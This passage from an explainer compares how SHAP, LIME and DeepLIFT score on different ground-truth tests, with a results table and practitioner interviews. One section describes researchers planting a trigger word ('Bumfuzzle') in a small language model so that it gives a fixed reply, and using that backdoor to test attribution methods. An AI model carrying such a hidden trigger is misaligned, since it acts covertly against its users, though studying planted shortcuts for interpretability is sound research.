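The plain gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, so it unsurprisingly came closest to this key. Its similarity score was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.64 for DeepLIFT, 0.60 for Kernel SHAP and 0.56 for LIME. Kernel SHAP used only 25 samples, but three features have only eight combinations, so poor sampling can't explain much of the gap.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Researchers can also teach a model a shortcut that they would recognise in an explanation. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They then checked that the model had learned the shortcut, and both of their versions gave the right reply every time the word appeared. This check makes a planted shortcut better evidence than a pattern in the data alone. The answer key gives that word all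 the credit for the reply.

One version answered roughly half of the school maths questions correctly, about the same as the original model. The other, trained harder on the trigger, fell to 8%. On this second version, deleting one word at a time assigned all the credit to the trigger, and Shapley value sampling assigned about two thirds of it there. On the first version, no method scored above 0.08.

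The trigger worked every time in both versions, so the check can't explain the difference. It shows that the word is enough to produce the reply, but other words in the prompt could still affect how probable the reply is. If they do in the first version, as seems likely, they deserve some credit and the key is wrong.

Planted shortcuts can reveal faults in other answer keys. Lee and colleagues also trained image classifiers on shapes that tended to appear against particular backgrounds. In a convolutional network, DeepLIFT placed 94% of its credit inside the shape when the backgrounds were balanced and 52% when they were unbalanced. With an answer key that marked only the shape, the drop would count as a failure of DeepLIFT, but the network had probably learned to use the background.

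A method that finds a planted word may still miss the unplanted shortcuts that matter in practice, which may be spread over many features. A single conspicuous cue is also a poor test of how a method divides joint effects among features.

### Marks made by people

ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, brings together seven English text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Other researchers have asked people to highlight the parts of an image that identify an object and combined the highlights into an "attention mask". An attribution method scores well if its largest values fall on what people marked.

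These marks record what a person would use, so a correct explanation of a model that relies on a shortcut scores badly against them. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a network that detects tumours by a small cross at the bottom of the X-rays. A correct explanation would highlight the cross, but a radiologist would mark the tumour. To address this problem, ERASER measures faithfulness separately, by deleting the words an explanation selects and seeing how the model's output changes.

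The participants whose consensus answers served as ground truth in 2019 had seen the model and gave numerical answers. Highlighted words usually don't show how much a word matters or whether it counts for or against the prediction, so they can't be used to tell SHAP's positive credits for the sickness score from LIME's negative ones.

### Shapley values as the key

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a benchmark that can use exact Shapley values as the ground truth. It generates features from a known distribution, so researchers can calculate a model's expected output given the values of any group of features. A method's score is the correlation between its attributions and those Shapley values.

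In the profit story, the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, and SHAP would score 1. LIME's shares of $2.33, $1.33 and $0 would score 0.99, and DeepLIFT's original winner-takes-all rule would score 0.76. SHAP scores highest because this score treats the Shapley values as the correct answer. The score also ignores scale, so a method that doubled every Shapley value would still score 1, even though its credits added up to twice the profit.

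Liu and colleagues recommend this test for methods that explicitly aim to approximate Shapley values, and it is a good test of those methods. For example, it can compare Kernel SHAP with a faster estimator. It can't show that LIME explains a model badly, because LIME doesn't estimate Shapley values.

Even SHAP can score lower if the reference attributions use a different convention for absent features than it does. XAI-Bench offers both the marginal and the conditional convention. Its designers suggest the marginal one for explaining why a model denied someone a loan, and the conditional one for finding which genes cause a response to a drug.

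### Removing features and watching the output

For models trained on real data, researchers usually remove the features that a method ranks highly and see how much the output changes. The 2017 test that turned an 8 into a 3 worked this way. Nobody has to know the right attribution in advance, but details of the scoring can determine the result.

XAI-Bench's faithfulness measure is the correlation between a method's attributions and the size of the change in the model's output when each feature is removed. In the sickness problem, removing either symptom raises the sickness score by 3, from 2 to 5, and removing congestion changes nothing. SHAP's attributions of 1, 1 and 0 correlate perfectly with changes of 3, 3 and 0. With a very narrow kernel, LIME's attributions are −3, −3 and 0, which match what each symptom adds when the other is present. LIME still gets the worst possible faithfulness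 score, −1, because the published formula uses the absolute size of the change but keeps the sign of the attribution.

Some measures give high scores to explanations that contain no information. Average Drop hides the parts of an image that an explanation marks as unimportant and measures how much the model's confidence falls. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map that marks every pixel as fully important gets the best possible score, because Average Drop then hides nothing. A map with a value of 0.5 at almost every pixel scored about as well as real methods, even on a composite measure that researchers had designed to prevent this.

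A deeper problem is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything the model was trained on. If confidence falls when grey squares cover part of a photograph, the squares may have hidden important evidence, or the model may be reacting to the squares themselves. Baer and colleagues compared removal scores with scores based on known feature locations in artificial time series. They used three attribution methods, none of them SHAP, LIME or DeepLIFT, but their results concern the measures themselves. The average correlations between the two kinds of score ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Explanations for one class scored better on location in seven of eight datasets, while explanations for the other class scored better on removal in six. Location keys have faults too, so the disagreement doesn't show which measure is wrong.

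Researchers can remove the features from the training data too and train a new model, so that the altered inputs are familiar to it. But the new model may work differently from the one being explained. If two features carry the same information and the original model uses only one, the new model can use the other, and the feature the original model relied on will look unimportant. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining can fail in this way when features are strongly correlated.

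### Logical relevance

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, by Huang and Marques-Silva, counts a feature as relevant only if it belongs to a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. This definition, which involves no averaging, can also serve as a standard for checking attributions.

By this key, SHAP's attribution of −0.125 to the missing cough is wrong in the model that outputs 1 for a fever or a cough, since the patient's fever alone guaranteed the output. But SHAP measures something different, because it also counts the case where the fever is not yet known. In that case, learning that there is no cough lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5.

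A different payoff removes the problem, so the example isn't an objection to the Shapley value itself. Suppose the payoff for a group of features is 1 if their values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. The payoff for the fever is then 1 with or without the missing cough, so the Shapley values are 1 for the fever and 0 for the cough.

Logical relevance is also limited as an answer key because it doesn't measure how much each input contributes. In the rent model, the flat's size and floor guarantee a rent of exactly 900 only together, so both are relevant, but the key can't show that one accounts for 100 of the difference from a typical flat and the other for 60. Relevance also depends on which inputs count as possible, which is again a choice between describing the model and describing the data. If a model uses only fever, a cough is irrelevant over all conceivable patients. But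 if everyone with a cough also has a fever, a cough guarantees the output among patients who can exist, so it becomes relevant.

### How the three methods score

The table lists results from 2025 and 2026 where researchers tested at least two of the methods on the same task. Arrows show whether higher or lower is better. Multiple numbers in a cell follow the order of the models or metrics in that row. For Lee and colleagues' networks, the first number is for a network with hand-set weights and the second is for one trained on the same task. "Other SHAP" means Shapley value sampling in Lee and colleagues' rows, T-SHAP (a version for time series) in the time-series row, and DeepExplainer (the shap package's method for neural networks) in Katakam's rows.

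| Key | Model or task | Metric | Kernel SHAP | Other SHAP | LIME | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: removal to a reference | Weighted sum | Squared error ↓ | 0.000; 0.002 | 0.000; 0.001 | 0.000; 0.001 | 0.000; 0.003 |
| Same | Cancelling features | Squared error ↓ | 0.470; 0.574 | 0.055; 0.068 | 0.179; 0.253 | 0.175; 0.061 |
| Same | Interacting features | Squared error ↓ | 0.128; 0.131 | 0.073; 0.074 | 0.099; 0.104 | 0.000; 0.089 |
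| Same | Zero as a meaningful value | Squared error ↓ | 0.000; 0.301 | 0.000; 0.218 | 0.000; 0.247 | 0.000; 0.351 |
| Lee and colleagues: equal shares | AND | Squared error ↓ | 0.355; 0.187 | 0.010; 0.045 | 0.064; 0.072 | 0.000; 0.045 |
| Same | OR | Squared error ↓ | 0.352; 0.180 | 0.010; 0.034 | 0.064; 0.063 | 0.000; 0.033 |
| Lee and colleagues: features without effect | Class probabilities | Squared credit to those features ↓ | 0.000; 0.007 | 0.000; 0.001 | 0.000; 0.004 | 62.915; 0.002 |
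| Lee and colleagues: planted word | Language model, trained lightly; trained harder | Credit on the word ↑ | 0.013; 0.135 | 0.057; 0.669 | 0.018; 0.367 | – |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues: removal of a part | Bird silhouettes, ResNet50 | Similarity ↑; AUC ↑; divergence ↓ | 0.342; 0.848; 1.551 | – | 0.293; 0.932; 1.217 | 0.380; 0.555; 1.895 |
| Same | Outlines as time series, MultiRocket | Similarity ↑; AUC ↑; divergence ↓ | 0.007; 0.500; 5.315 | 0.424; 0.490; 1.055 | 0.442; 0.646; 0.907 | – |
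| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues: one step down | Three features, small network | Similarity ↑; divergence ↓ | 0.601; 2.315 | – | 0.560; 3.806 | 0.636; 2.011 |
| Katakam: rule behind the data | Linear rule | Rank correlation ↑; top features found ↑; credit to noise ↓ | – | 0.642; 0.801; 0.160 | 0.696; 0.915; 0.172 | – |
| Same | Curved rule | Same three | – | 0.511; 0.515; 0.409 | 0.358; 0.423; 0.619 | – |
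| Same | Rule with products | Same three | – | 0.466; 0.478; 0.496 | 0.230; 0.367; 0.629 | – |
| Katakam: removal and retraining | Adult income; credit default | Accuracy kept ↓ | – | 0.3974; 0.3755 | 0.3951; 0.3743 | – |
| Domeniconi and colleagues: removal, stability and compactness | ImageNet: VGG11; ResNet18; Swin-Tiny; ConvNeXt-Tiny | Combined score ↑ | 0.25; 0.21; 0.18; 0.18 | – | 0.19; 0.14; 0.26; 0.22 | 0.54; 0.37; 0.07; 0.14 |

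No method is best throughout, and the ranking can change with the metric even when the key and the model stay the same. On the bird silhouettes, DeepLIFT is the best of the three by similarity, which measures how much two distributions of credit overlap. It is the worst by divergence and by AUC, which measures how well a method separates important places from random ones. LIME is the worst by similarity and the best by AUC and divergence. LIME and Kernel SHAP also had some advantage because they scored image patches produced by a program that separates the bird from the background, while DeepLIFT scored single pixels.

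Kernel SHAP's near-zero similarity on time series probably comes from treating every moment as a separate feature, rather than from Shapley values themselves. A series could have 1,251 moments. T-SHAP, which also uses Shapley values but groups neighbouring moments into windows, did almost as well as LIME on similarity.

Katakam's results show most clearly that the ranking changes with the task. LIME beats SHAP on two of three metrics when the rule is linear, as one would expect of a method that fits a linear model, and loses on all three when the rule is nonlinear. SHAP's advantage disappears when the test is to remove features and retrain the model on real data. LIME is slightly ahead on that test, but by no more than the results vary between runs. The retraining test also averages attributions over many people, so a method could explain individual predictions badly and still do well. Katakam's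 paper promotes a rival method, which led on most of the synthetic metrics but came last of five in the retraining test on the income data.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, DeepLIFT scores well above SHAP and LIME for VGG11 and ResNet18 but below both for Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Scores vary so much between images that the smaller differences mean little. The combined score also favors compact explanations, so a method could score lower for correctly showing that a network relied on most of the picture.

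The hand-set networks give the most precise results, but these results also depend most on how the key divides a joint effect. DeepLIFT's perfect score for interacting features depends on the order in which Lee and colleagues remove them. In a network trained on the same task, its error rises to 0.089, slightly above that of Shapley value sampling. The score can't show whether DeepLIFT works less well on the trained network or the trained network no longer follows the rule.

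### Choosing a method without a key

People who use these methods at work have to choose between them anyway. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Twenty-two of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed meant something different by disagreement than what Lundberg and Lee measured. All but one thought the numbers from different methods weren't directly comparable, since LIME's are coefficients and SHAP's are shares of an output. They looked at which features came top, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, such as the fraction of top features that two explanations share, and the fraction that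 also have the same rank or sign.

By such measures, SHAP and LIME agree completely on the profit story, where SHAP gives $3, $2 and $0 and LIME gives $2.33, $1.33 and $0. On the sickness score, the two methods pick out the same two symptoms but can give them opposite signs, which 19 of the 25 interviewees would count as disagreement. So these practitioners would care about the difference the 2017 study found on the sickness score, but not the one it found on the profit story.

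Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four real datasets of tables, text and images, and found that the methods often disagreed. (The low rank correlation that Sarpong and Commey cite comes from this study.) They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 data scientists and asked which they would rely on, and how they dealt with such conflicts in their own work. According to the paper, 86% used ad hoc heuristics or weren't sure what to do. Since 86% of 25 isn't a whole number, some people presumably didn't answer.

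One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan. In the first, a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the second, it counted in the applicant's favour. The interviewee would trust the model's prediction given the first explanation but not the second. That is a reasonable test of whether a lender should use the model, but it doesn't show which explanation is faithful. If the model treated bankruptcy as favourable, the second explanation was the faithful one. Removing the bankruptcy from the application, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the model again would show which way it pushed the result for that applicant.
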